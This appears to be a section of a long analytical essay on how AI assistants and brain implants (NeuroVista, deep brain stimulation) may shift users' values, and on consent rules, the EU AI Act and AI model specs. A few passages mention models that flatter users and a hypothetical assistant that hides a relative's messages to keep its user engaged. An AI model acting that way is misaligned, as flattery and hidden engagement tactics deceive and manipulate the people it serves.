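### Agreeing with one's old statement

In late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote a few sentences about how they wanted AI to behave. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 of them in September 2025 and showed them what they had written. By then the share using AI every day had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. Yet 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that their statement still reflected their preferences.

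The 92% refers only to participants' preferences for how a chatbot should behave, not to the personal values they also described in 2023. It therefore doesn't show that those values stayed the same over two years of growing AI use, since someone can keep wanting accurate answers from a chatbot while changing their mind about friendship, work or God.

The way the researchers asked also made agreement likely. They showed people their own earlier statements and asked whether these still applied. Answering that is much easier than writing a new statement, and seeing their own words may make people want to seem consistent. When given the chance to edit the text, 46.8% did, though the changes were usually small. The check was reasonable for Kirk and colleagues' purpose, which was to find out whether they could still use the old statements to personalise a model.

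People can also keep using the same word while changing what they mean by it. Someone who asked for "helpful" answers in 2023 might have wanted sources to read, and by 2025 might want a decision. Only the preference for personalised guidance clearly became more common, rising from 42.2% of the statements in 2023 to 49.8% in 2025. People may reward something different from what they ask for. In the same study, participants gave higher ratings to models that flattered them more, even after the researchers controlled for answer length.

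To find out whether people's values had changed, researchers would have to ask about those values directly, without showing them their earlier answers. Suppose Ana wrote in 2023 that an assistant should be polite, accurate and quick. She could happily sign that again at step five whether or not she still thought a letter to someone in mourning should take the writer some effort.

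## Reports from people with brain implants

Ana's values may have changed too slowly for her to notice, but some people with brain implants can name the month, or even the minute, they began to feel different. Their doctors can sometimes switch the device off and ask them again.

### A device that predicted seizures

People with severe epilepsy often can't tell when the next seizure is coming, so even having a bath alone can be dangerous. In 2010 a Seattle company called NeuroVista was testing an implant in Australia designed to warn them. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) describes how it worked. Surgeons laid electrodes on the surface of the brain and ran wires under the skin to a transmitter near the collarbone, which sent recordings to a hand-held unit that showed when a seizure was likely. The implant only provided warnings and did not stimulate the brain.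 The patient decided whether to take a drug, lie down or carry on.

The software had to learn each patient's brain activity. According to The New Yorker's *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (2021), the first recordings were so strange that the researchers nearly abandoned the trial before realising that the brain was reacting to the surgery. The reaction settled down after a couple of months. The software then had to record about half a dozen of a patient's typical seizures before the researchers could tune it to predict the next one. The software worked remarkably well for three of the ten patients who completed the trial.

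Fifteen people received the implant. Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six of them, five in person and one by email.

| Patient | Sense of control | Sense of self |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More in control | Same person, with more confidence |
| 2 | More confident | Saw the effects as a natural consequence of the software |
| 3 | Felt she had no control | Felt different from everyone, and became depressed |
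| 4 | Ignored the device | Did not see it as part of the self |
| 5 | More confident in some respects | Reported nothing |
| 6 | More confident and more capable | "It became me" |

Patient 6 had hated her epilepsy, which she blamed for depression and teasing. The device felt alien to her at first, then like a teddy bear that was there every night, and finally like part of herself. She slept better, could bake and take baths safely, and felt she could do anything. Greater freedom doesn't fully explain why she came to identify with a machine, though gaining that much might make anyone feel like a new person. Patient 1 also felt free to do what he wanted, and he didn't think the device had changed him as a person.

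Patient 3 had coped with epilepsy by pretending that she didn't have it. The device made this impossible because it was "always beeping and always red". With the device, she felt strange all the time instead of only during seizures. She then became depressed, which she recognised because she had been depressed before.

The New Yorker interviewed another user, Hannah Galvin, whose story is so similar that she may be Patient 3. Galvin's device was correctly predicting up to a hundred tiny seizures a day that neither she nor her doctors had known about. She could have agreed in advance to a device that might reveal unwelcome things, but nobody could have told her how much it would reveal. When a journalist asked her about the trial at the time, she said her life was fine. "I was too young to tell the truth," she explained years later. A researcher relying on her first answer would have counted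 her as content.

Gilbert and colleagues suggest that doctors may be justified in refusing experimental implants to people whose illness already troubles their self-image. This might have spared Patient 3, but a strict version of the rule could also have excluded Patient 6, who seems to have gained the most. Gilbert and colleagues also suggest preparing patients for the possibility that they will see themselves differently, which would not have prevented Patient 6 from getting the implant.

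### Taking the device out

For *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), Gilbert, Ienca and Cook interviewed one woman from the trial over six years. The Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* (2023) identifies her as Rita Leggett. Before the implant she had about three seizures a month. Afterwards she took a drug whenever the device warned her, and she had no seizures during the two-year trial. When she took the drug and had no seizure, she couldn't tell whether the drug had prevented one or the warning had been false, so either way she could take the result as a reason to trust the device more.

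Leggett is very probably Patient 6. She was the sixth and last person Gilbert reached, and The New Yorker quotes her talking about finding herself with the device in almost the same words as Patient 6. The interview study and the case report therefore should not count as separate cases of someone merging with an implant. Gilbert first contacted Leggett in 2015, about two years after she lost the device, so she was describing something she already missed.

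Leggett lost her implant because NeuroVista ran out of money. The battery was designed to last three years, and no company would be left to help if a wire broke or the wound became infected. Leggett tried to buy the implant, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage to pay for it. She was the last person in the trial to have it removed. Her seizures returned, and she told the researchers that she always felt as if she had left something behind.

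Ienca and colleagues argue that the company had created a new person and that "as soon as the device was explanted, that person was terminated", according to MIT Technology Review's *A brain implant changed her life*. This is hard to accept because, after the removal, the woman remembered the device, was still married to the man she had met while she had it, and grieved for what she had lost. If the operation had ended one person's life, the woman who grieved would not have been the person who suffered the loss.

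The case report's summary also makes a more plausible claim, that removing the implant took away new abilities to decide and act. The implant had let Leggett go out and make plans without fearing a seizure, and she could no longer do so after it was removed. That is a serious loss even if she remained the same person throughout.

The loss might be greater still if the device had become part of her mind, as Clark and Chalmers argued Otto's notebook was part of his. Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, examine her case using both theories that allow the mind to extend beyond the brain and theories that don't. *Consent in flux* distinguishes a device used as an external tool, which could be replaced like a broken keyboard, from one that the user has incorporated into their body and actions. Leggett's grief suggests that her device was more than a replaceable tool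 to her, but it can't establish that the device was literally part of her, because people also grieve for houses and dogs.

Some of what she gained outlasted the device. Before the trial, seizures often left her too confused to notice the signs that came before them. Later she learned to recognise a "flip-floppy feeling" and take her medicine, sometimes after asking her husband. By 2021 The New Yorker was describing her as free of seizures. The implant seems to have helped her develop a skill, whereas Ana's assistant took over one Ana already had. Leggett still said she would love another device.

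Her case carries a lot of weight because there are so few others. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* systematically reviewed about a hundred studies on removing such devices and found only seven in which identity was integral to the discussion.

### Which state to ask

Unlike the seizure device, which left its users to decide what to do, DBS can alter the state of mind in which people make decisions. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004) describes a 62-year-old man who became manic three years after starting DBS for Parkinson's disease. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and a mood-stabilising drug didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the current, his judgement returned but his Parkinson's symptoms left him bedridden. They could find no setting that let him both think clearly and move acceptably well.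 Leentjens (2017), retelling the case, explains that the range of usable settings had narrowed as the disease progressed.

One man with a brain implant could live in a nursing home without stimulation, clear-headed but severely disabled, or in a psychiatric ward with it, able to move but manic. His doctors considered him incompetent to decide while he was manic, so they asked him while the stimulation was off. He chose stimulation and the ward, and they had him legally committed, as he wished.

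This man decided with a clear head to enter a period of madness, whereas Odysseus had decided to protect himself from one. That doesn't make this man's choice incompetent, since he had lived in both states and so knew more about his options than Paul's prospective parents do. His memories of mania may have been too favorable, and someone who can't get out of bed has a strong reason to choose whatever will let him move. But people often have to choose between two bad options, and the doctors had at least asked him when he could understand both.

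Philosophers disagree about why his choice deserved respect. According to *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter, 2026), Felicitas Kraemer thinks the choice had more to do with authenticity, or being truly oneself, while Walter Glannon discusses it in terms of autonomy. Richter considers such interpretations somewhat speculative, since Kraemer's rests on one patient's testimony. The man may simply have wanted to move, which is a good enough reason whether or not the choice reflected his true self.

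It is harder to see how he could have changed his mind. Once he was manic again, his doctors would have had reason to discount any request he made, including a request to stop. They could have reduced the current from time to time and asked him again, though this would have left him bedridden for a while.

### A sudden liking for Johnny Cash

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a much less troubling change. The patient, Mr B., had lived for 46 years with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), which causes recurring unwanted thoughts or an urge to repeat actions such as washing and checking. Surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward. Within six months, after stimulation and behavioural therapy, his score on a standard OCD scale had fallen from 33 (extremely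 severe) to 8 (mild).

Around that time he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He had listened to the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch songs for decades, but now he listened almost exclusively to Johnny Cash. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and never tired of them. When the stimulators ran down or accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites.

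This pattern is good evidence that his new taste depended on the stimulation, though nobody tested it by switching the current off without his knowledge. It doesn't show how the current affected his taste. Mr B. felt confident and calm after treatment, and when he listened to Cash he imagined himself as the hero of a film. The stimulation may have changed his taste indirectly, by giving him a confidence that the songs suited. The change also depended on his happening to hear one of Cash's songs on the radio.

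In this report's terms, his preference changed, but nothing suggests that his values did. He knew where the new taste had come from and didn't mind, so the taste would pass Christman's test. It would have been more worrying if he had lost interest in his wife whenever the implant was charged.

He also took part, under the name Adrian, in an interview study by de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2017), *Becoming more oneself?* He had become more open and spontaneous, and thought he was turning into the man he would have been without OCD, partly because he noticed his father's habits in himself. His wife didn't complain about the music and was glad that he suffered less, but she felt, "This is not the man I married". He talked to strangers, spoke at length about DBS research and didn't notice when he was annoying people. At other settings his compulsions returned immediately, so the couple had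 to choose between his illness and the strain on their marriage.

### Does stimulation change personality?

The New Yorker describes a 2006 French study in which 65% of patients saw their marriage or relationship break down within two years of receiving an implant, and 64% wanted to leave their careers. One patient felt like an electronic doll. But a marriage built around caring for a sick person may fail when that person gets better, even if the treatment has no direct effect on personality.

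In 2018 Frederic Gilbert and two other researchers reviewed the literature and argued that the ethical debate had gone beyond the evidence. As Pugh (2020) explains in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, they found a lot of speculation but little evidence about how often personality changes happen or whether deep brain stimulation causes them. They still thought the possibility of such changes mattered ethically. Their caution is a good standard for judging the later claim, which Gilbert also signed, that removing Leggett's device had ended a person.

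The changes could also have other causes. The disease may progress, doctors usually reduce patients' medication, and people have to adjust to living without symptoms. Hope matters too. De Haan and colleagues cite a trial of DBS for severe depression in which 3 of 15 patients improved with the current on and 2 of 14 with it off. A direct effect is still plausible in some cases, since the Parkinson's patient's mania and Mr B.'s taste in music both depended on the current.

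De Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had received DBS for OCD between six months and seven and a half years earlier. Thirteen felt that they had become more themselves, four felt that they hadn't changed as people, and one felt less herself. Some of the thirteen said they had become a different person, because they were finally who they really were. Others said they were not a different person, because the changes only showed who they were without OCD.

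We can't infer from these numbers how common each experience is. The researchers deliberately chose a varied group, and therapists sometimes recommended patients who were good at describing their experiences. All 18 had also wanted to change, since OCD affects what people think and do. A healthy person who liked their life would probably be less pleased if surgery changed it.

De Haan and colleagues conclude that most participants had changed how they behaved and dealt with others, but had kept their values and general outlook. One woman, whom they call Janet, fits this description less well. She used to listen to people and try to help them, and cared more about preserving a friendship than about her own feelings. After DBS she spoke her mind, lost friends and became less interested in others. She also could no longer concentrate enough to read, and felt less creative when she painted. She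 disliked some of these changes but thought she was now closer to who she really was, because OCD had made her adapt too much to other people.

Janet could be right. If she had helped people mainly because she was afraid to refuse, she might have lost that fear and kept whatever concern she had for them. But she was unhappy about caring less, which suggests that something she valued had weakened. Asking whether she felt like herself or whether her compulsions had improved would not reveal this.

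Pugh's paper helps separate these questions. Deep brain stimulation (DBS) is very unlikely to replace one person with another, since it leaves most psychological links in place. It is more likely to affect the story by which people understand their lives. Philosophers disagree about which changes matter. Karsten Witt and colleagues look at what has changed, and worry most about changes to core attitudes on which many others depend. Schechtman looks at how the change came about and whether it truthfully fits the person's life story.

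Mr B.'s liking for Cash had an unusual origin, but few of his other attitudes depended on it, so it raises little concern under Witt's approach. Janet's interest in other people affected her friendships and how she spent her days, so losing it matters more, even though she could explain the change. Her explanation would satisfy Schechtman only if it were true, and she had no way to find out what she would have been like without OCD.

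Françoise Baylis objects that if every disruption to a life story threatens identity, so do illness and many other major events. She also thinks that consenting to DBS may explain the changes well enough to make them part of a patient's story. This explanation works better for changes the patient hoped for. Janet consented to surgery to reduce her compulsions, which doesn't explain why she would care less about her friends.

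Pugh leaves open which theory is best, but argues that asking patients whether they like a change gives only a superficial understanding of why it matters to them. A change can be unwelcome and still feel authentic, as some of Janet's did. Personality questionnaires may not help much either. Pugh cites a study of 27 people with Parkinson's disease in which interviews revealed important changes that the standard scales had missed.

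### When the family notices first

Patients may also fail to notice a change. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) reports on two people with Parkinson's disease who moved much better after DBS and complained of no side effects. Their families reported harmful behaviour caused by hypomania, a milder form of mania, and adjusting the current stopped it. In another study cited by de Haan and colleagues, relatives noticed that people with Parkinson's disease acted with less forethought after surgery, but the patients reported no such change.

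Families aren't neutral judges. Mr B.'s wife had good reason to dislike being embarrassed in public, but she had probably never known him without OCD. A relative may also have preferred a patient who was too anxious to argue. Doctors can learn more from these disagreements by asking for examples, because "he spent our savings in a week" is easier to check than "he isn't himself".

### Implants in 2026

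In 2021 The New Yorker reported that at least 200,000 people had some kind of neural implant. Far fewer have BCIs that let them control a computer or produce speech. Tu (2026) writes in a safety review that these devices are beginning to move from short laboratory sessions to long-term use at home. The evidence comes from small groups of patients, some of whom appear in more than one study. Tu's harms to monitor include losing a function that someone has come to depend on, which would include a loss like Leggett's.

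Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the middle of his neck, received the first implant in a trial run by Elon Musk's company Neuralink. In Scientific American's *What It's like to Live with a Brain Chip*, he says he can't feel the implant at all, although it has let him "reconnect with the world". Leggett had to carry a unit that lit up when her device was advising her, but Arbaugh would find it harder to notice if his implant gradually changed how he acted.

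Gilbert (2025), in *The Psychological Impacts of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces on Human Agency and Autonomy*, describes a trial with one quadriplegic patient and suggests that long-term use can make people feel profoundly integrated with the device. As that feeling grows, users may find it harder to tell their own actions from the software's mistakes.

This would matter most with devices that produce speech. When a paralysed person tries to speak, software estimates from their brain activity which sounds they are attempting. The estimates contain many errors, so a language model helps to choose a plausible sentence. In simplified form, the system picks the words with the highest score:

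score(words) = P(signals | words) × P(words)

Each sentence's score is how well the brain signals fit the words, multiplied by the probability the language model gives those words in general. Suppose a man tries to say "I feel old", and the signals fit that sentence twice as well as "I feel cold" (0.6 against 0.3). If the language model gives "I feel cold" four times the probability (0.04 against 0.01), "I feel old" scores 0.006 and "I feel cold" scores 0.012. The screen then shows "I feel cold", and people respond to a sentence he wasn't trying to say.

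The numbers are invented. Without a language model, the same man might produce a string of sounds that nobody could understand, but the model's corrections favour what people usually say. Researchers can measure accuracy by asking someone to attempt a sentence shown on a screen and counting the wrong words. In conversation, though, only the speaker knows which sentence they intended. This measure also ignores how much an error changes the meaning, so "cold" in place of "old" counts the same as "a" in place of "the".

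He could reject the sentence and try again, if the device lets him. But this takes effort, and a tired man may accept something close enough. Röttger and colleagues' participants, who could type, often preferred an AI's version of their opinions to their own. Implant users might do the same, or they might guard their words more carefully because each one is so hard to produce. A good test would show users several candidate sentences, including unusual ones, and later ask what they had meant to say. Ana can compare the assistant's letter with her rough notes, but a man who can't speak or write has no such record.

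### Healthy people

Companies have announced plans for implants that would enhance human abilities as well as restore them. There is no evidence yet on how such implants would affect the identity or values of healthy people. Patients' experiences are a poor guide to this, because an implant that relieves an illness can let people do things they already wanted to do. Leggett, for example, wanted to go out alone long before her device made it safer.

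Nine of de Haan and colleagues' participants tried to judge whether a change was really theirs by remembering what they had been like before OCD, which for some meant thinking back to childhood. Healthy users would find this comparison easier, because they and their friends would only have to remember what they were like the week before surgery. But a healthy user who then lost interest in those friends couldn't explain it, as Janet did, by saying that an illness had made them too eager to please.

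## Consent rules in medicine, law and AI companies

Janet agreed to an operation for her compulsions, and afterwards she was less interested in her friends. Her doctors could have warned her that something like this might happen, but nobody could have told her how likely it was. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 77 publications on the ethics of deep brain stimulation and similar treatments. Sixty-five were opinion pieces or literature reviews, 10 were interview studies and only 2 contained quantitative data.

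### What implant patients agree to

In *Deep Brain Stimulation*, Sremic, Krsek and Baticic (2025) list changes in personality and self-perception among the possible effects of deep brain stimulation (DBS) surgery, and say doctors should explain the balance of risks and benefits openly. But including these changes on a consent form may do little to inform patients. Shaw and colleagues report that many patients in several studies remembered key consent information poorly after DBS. Patients who are desperate for relief may also overestimate the benefits.

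Some changes are hard to describe in advance. Shaw and colleagues mention a woman whose severe Tourette's syndrome, which causes involuntary movements and sounds, improved greatly after DBS. She preferred her new, more "normal" self, while her family worried that her political and religious views had changed. A warning about changes in "personality" would hardly have prepared them for this. The stimulation may not have changed her views directly, since someone whose symptoms have eased may meet new people and hear new arguments.

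Several ethicists in the review want doctors to keep reassessing consent with the patient and the family. Doctors could do this at follow-up appointments, but they can also adjust a stimulator without asking whether the patient, now knowing its effects, still wants the treatment. US research rules provide for telling participants about significant new findings that might affect their willingness to continue. That would include a fault in the device, but it's less clear that it would include a change in one patient's behaviour, such as a husband's remark that his wife no longer rings her friends.

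The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, revised in 2024, requires sponsors and researchers to arrange in advance for participants to keep a treatment after a trial ends if they still need it and it has proved beneficial and reasonably safe. An ethics committee must approve any exception. Sponsors and researchers must also explain these arrangements when they ask for consent. This is the right rule for someone like Leggett, who lost her seizure device when its maker ran out of money, but a bankrupt company can't keep such a promise unless it has already set money aside.

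Nobody owes Ana anything similar. If the company that makes her assistant closed, she might lose the list of birthdays and any record of whom she used to write to. Giving her a few months' notice and a copy of those records would cost the company very little. Medicine's consent rules are harder to apply to her case, because a form she signed at step one would have described only a spelling checker.

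### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. A patient's consent allows a doctor to operate, but *Chapter II*, an online guide to the Act, explains that consent does not make a prohibited AI practice lawful. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

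*Article 5* of the Act applies to AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques, but only if all the other conditions set out by the law firm DLA Piper (2025) also hold. Ana's case would look quite different if the company secretly timed its suggestions for evenings when she is tired.

| Condition | Ana, with open suggestions | Ana, with secret timing |
|---|---|---|
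| The system uses a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | No | Probably |
| The technique materially distorts her behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision | No | Arguably |
| She makes a decision she would not otherwise have made | Doubtful for any single step | Possibly |
| Significant harm is reasonably likely | Hard to prove | Hard to prove |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers harmful distortion that nobody intended, despite the word "purposefully". DLA Piper adds that, under the draft guidelines, no human need intend to deceive as long as the system uses the technique. Ana's assistant hid nothing, but if training on user ratings had led it to hide her brother's messages to keep her talking to it, its maker couldn't have escaped the ban by pointing out that nobody had planned this.

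The third condition concerns a decision. Ana would probably have accepted each step even if fully informed about it, but she never decided on all five together.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are not binding, but they explain how the Commission interprets the ban. A summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, lists systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm according to the guidelines. One is a companion chatbot designed to be more engaging without manipulation or deception. The French trial in which people became lonelier after confiding in AI every day casts some doubt on this example. But even if further trials confirmed the harm, the ban would not apply to such a chatbot, because it would still not use a forbidden technique.

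Another example is a system that uses subliminal techniques to encourage people to stop smoking. The ban doesn't cover it because it does no harm. The ban therefore protects people from hidden changes to their preferences only when those changes harm them, whereas Colburn's account of autonomy would condemn such changes even when the result was good for them. The ban is sensible, but it has little to do with whether Ana's new preferences are her own.

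### Brain data and companion chatbots

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require special legal protection for brain activity and information from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court applied the amendment in a case about a headset that the American company Emotiv sold to consumers. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment, had bought one and complained about how the company stored his brain data. The court ordered Emotiv to delete the data and held that using it for research required his express consent.

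UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent, advises against non-medical use in children, and recommends that governments regulate products that may influence behaviour or encourage addiction. The last provision comes close to Ana's situation, but it concerns devices that read or alter the nervous system. Some American states have also extended privacy law to neural data. Connecticut's protection took effect in July 2026.

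Ana's assistant learned from her letters how she writes to her brother. It has never recorded a brain signal, but the letters may reveal more about what she cares about than a consumer headset could. Privacy law might give her some control over them, though even keeping them perfectly secure would not make her less reliant on the assistant.

California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, applies even to products without a brain sensor. Operators must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must remind known minors every three hours to take a break. Ana already knows that her assistant is software, and the reminders wouldn't apply to her because she is an adult who uses it for only ten minutes an evening. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a similar AI label, it did not reduce persuasion.

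### What AI companies want from their models

AI companies' documents come closer to addressing Ana's problem than the law does. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out how the company wants its model to behave. Claude should not encourage reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, and acceptable reliance is the kind the person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. But if they have said they want to improve their own abilities, Claude should take this into account.

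The constitution doesn't specify which answer counts, the one Ana reaches by reflecting on the first day or the one she reaches at step five. One of its aims is for AI to help people reflect in ways they would endorse, but two years with an assistant may also change what Ana regards as a good way to reflect.

The constitution's test for manipulation is more definite. It treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or expects that they would be upset to find out. This is close to Christman's test, but Claude should apply it before influencing the person, which makes it more useful here. The test would catch the secret timing but might miss a biased suggestion, because people who don't think the suggestion influenced them have little reason to be upset.

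The constitution also suggests that Claude imagine a thousand different people sending the same message and choose the best answer for the whole group. If a thousand people asked for a draft condolence letter, writing a good one would usually be right. Some would be ill, some would be writing in their second language, and some would use the draft to get started. This exercise helps Claude allow for differences between people, but Claude can't learn from it that one of them has asked for the same thing every month for two years.

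The company's tests have a similar gap. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* focuses on how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm, and on reducing sycophancy. Researchers can grade both by reading conversations, but to test for slow change in users, they would have to follow the same people for months.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to judge situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

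This standard is stricter than Anthropic's in one respect. If Ana can no longer write a difficult letter, her ability to act for herself has weakened, even if she endorses the arrangement. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the document. If the support for agency is one of these defaults, a company that built a letter-writing service on OpenAI's model could turn that support off.

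*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on what the model should do when people might later regret a request. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can point out consequences and help them think again, but it should not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as their actual decision. This is a good rule for the email, which the sender may regret by morning. Any regret Ana felt might come years later, and no single letter would be the obvious one to question.

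The updated document also has guidance on using earlier conversations and memories to understand what people want. With this information, a model could detect that Ana had stopped revising her drafts, but it could equally treat this as evidence that she likes them as they are and offer to do more. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. An example of someone whose wishes had changed along with their use of the assistant would have been more useful.

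### Asking again

These rules don't cover Ana's case, for different reasons. Medical consent centres on a particular treatment, the European ban applies only to manipulative techniques, and brain-data laws apply only when a device records the brain. The companies' documents address reliance, but mostly as guidance on how to answer the current user.

One remedy is to renew consent by showing Ana a letter from before step one beside a recent one, listing the decisions that the assistant had taken over, and offering to return any of them. She could then judge the whole change for the first time. A yearly message asking if she is happy with her assistant would achieve little, because she is happy and would click "yes". Like a general warning about biased suggestions, it would tell her nothing specific.

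The answer would still come from the changed Ana, so renewal can't show that the change was good. It would, however, help her notice changes she had missed. If silence counts as agreement, the company has a reason to make the message easy to ignore. Letting the assistant's permission to choose recipients lapse after six months would instead give the company a reason to get her attention. A cousin might then get no birthday letter because Ana was busy that week, but the assistant could avoid this by going back one step and asking her before each letter.

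### Time without the assistant

A period without the AI, such as the month of writing alone that Ana could have asked for in her note, would give her information that no form could. Going without the AI would be much easier for her than going without treatment was for the man with Parkinson's disease who had to choose between mania and being bedridden, because writing a few letters badly would do her no lasting harm.

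The break has to be long enough to be a fair test of what Ana wants. Participants in Liu and colleagues' study did worse minutes after losing their assistant, which may partly have been annoyance, and Ana's first evening of writing alone would likewise be a poor test. A month would be fairer, but a friend might need a prompt reply during that time. She could instead write some of her letters herself all year round.

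How many letters she would need to write herself depends on how quickly her skill fades. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, with the decay setting used earlier, writing half of them would leave her skill at 0.33, and writing one in five would leave it at only 0.11. Nobody has measured the real rate, so these figures justify checking her letters from time to time but don't justify a rule. It is also unreasonable to ask some people to spend time without AI. A man who can't write because of a stroke, for example, would learn only that he still needed help.

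Even Ana might write one letter in five well, as an exercise, and stop caring who wrote the others. Metacognitive feedback, which helped people practising fractions ask for fewer complete answers, has the same limit.

### A record of what she cared about

Doctors already record a baseline before deep brain stimulation (DBS). Sremic and colleagues recommend assessing patients' thinking and mood before surgery and again afterwards, so that doctors can compare the results. They also note that caregivers see some personality changes more clearly than patients do. The assessments are better at detecting a decline in verbal fluency, the most commonly reported cognitive change in Parkinson's patients after DBS, than a loss of interest in friends.

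Ana's record would have to be about values, but "Friendship matters to me" would be useless because she could agree with it at any step. She might instead write down what she would do on hearing that a friend's husband had died, which parts of that she would never hand over to an AI, and why. Two years later, she should answer the same questions before rereading her old answers, unlike Kirk and colleagues' participants, who had theirs in front of them. Her brother could also answer them about her, since he may have noticed something she hasn't.

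The assistant should probably not have access to the record. With a copy, it could pull her back towards her old values, as in Tomašev and colleagues' model, or make its suggestions sound consistent with those values. A paper record kept in a drawer would be safer, and would also prevent the company from holding a very personal document.

If the two sets of answers differed, Ana would know that something had changed, but not whether she had lost anything. The record is mainly useful because it lets her revisit her old reasons and argue with them. If she could choose only one remedy, she would probably learn more from regularly writing unaided, because that tests what she does as well as what she says. But the record takes only an hour to write, and she has to write it before she changes.

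### Whether this is paternalistic

An adult like Ana who would rather not write her own letters doesn't obviously need a company to check on her. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly argues that if the company trained models to decide which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people. The constitution for Claude also describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. It warns that training Claude always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might teach it to care more about protecting itself than about helping. An assistant that always urged Ana to write her own letters could go wrong in the same way.

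The objection is strong against compulsory breaks and an assistant that refuses to help, but weaker against measures Ana can decline. Showing her an old letter once a year interferes with her far less than putting a finished draft on the screen every time, which the company already does. She should be able to turn the reminders off, preferably after seeing at least one. The reminders would not be worth the interruption for help with spelling.

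A second objection is that comparing people with their old statements treats every difference as damage. A man who wrote down his values at twenty may be glad to have lost half of them by forty. This would be a serious problem if the assistant restored the old values or if his family could enforce them. If he only has to reread them, he can explain what changed his mind and throw the page away. The remedies could also reduce an assistant's influence on someone. Ana's assistant still writes to her brother in the cheerful style of her early letters. If she wrote to him herself for a month, she might find that she has more to tell him.
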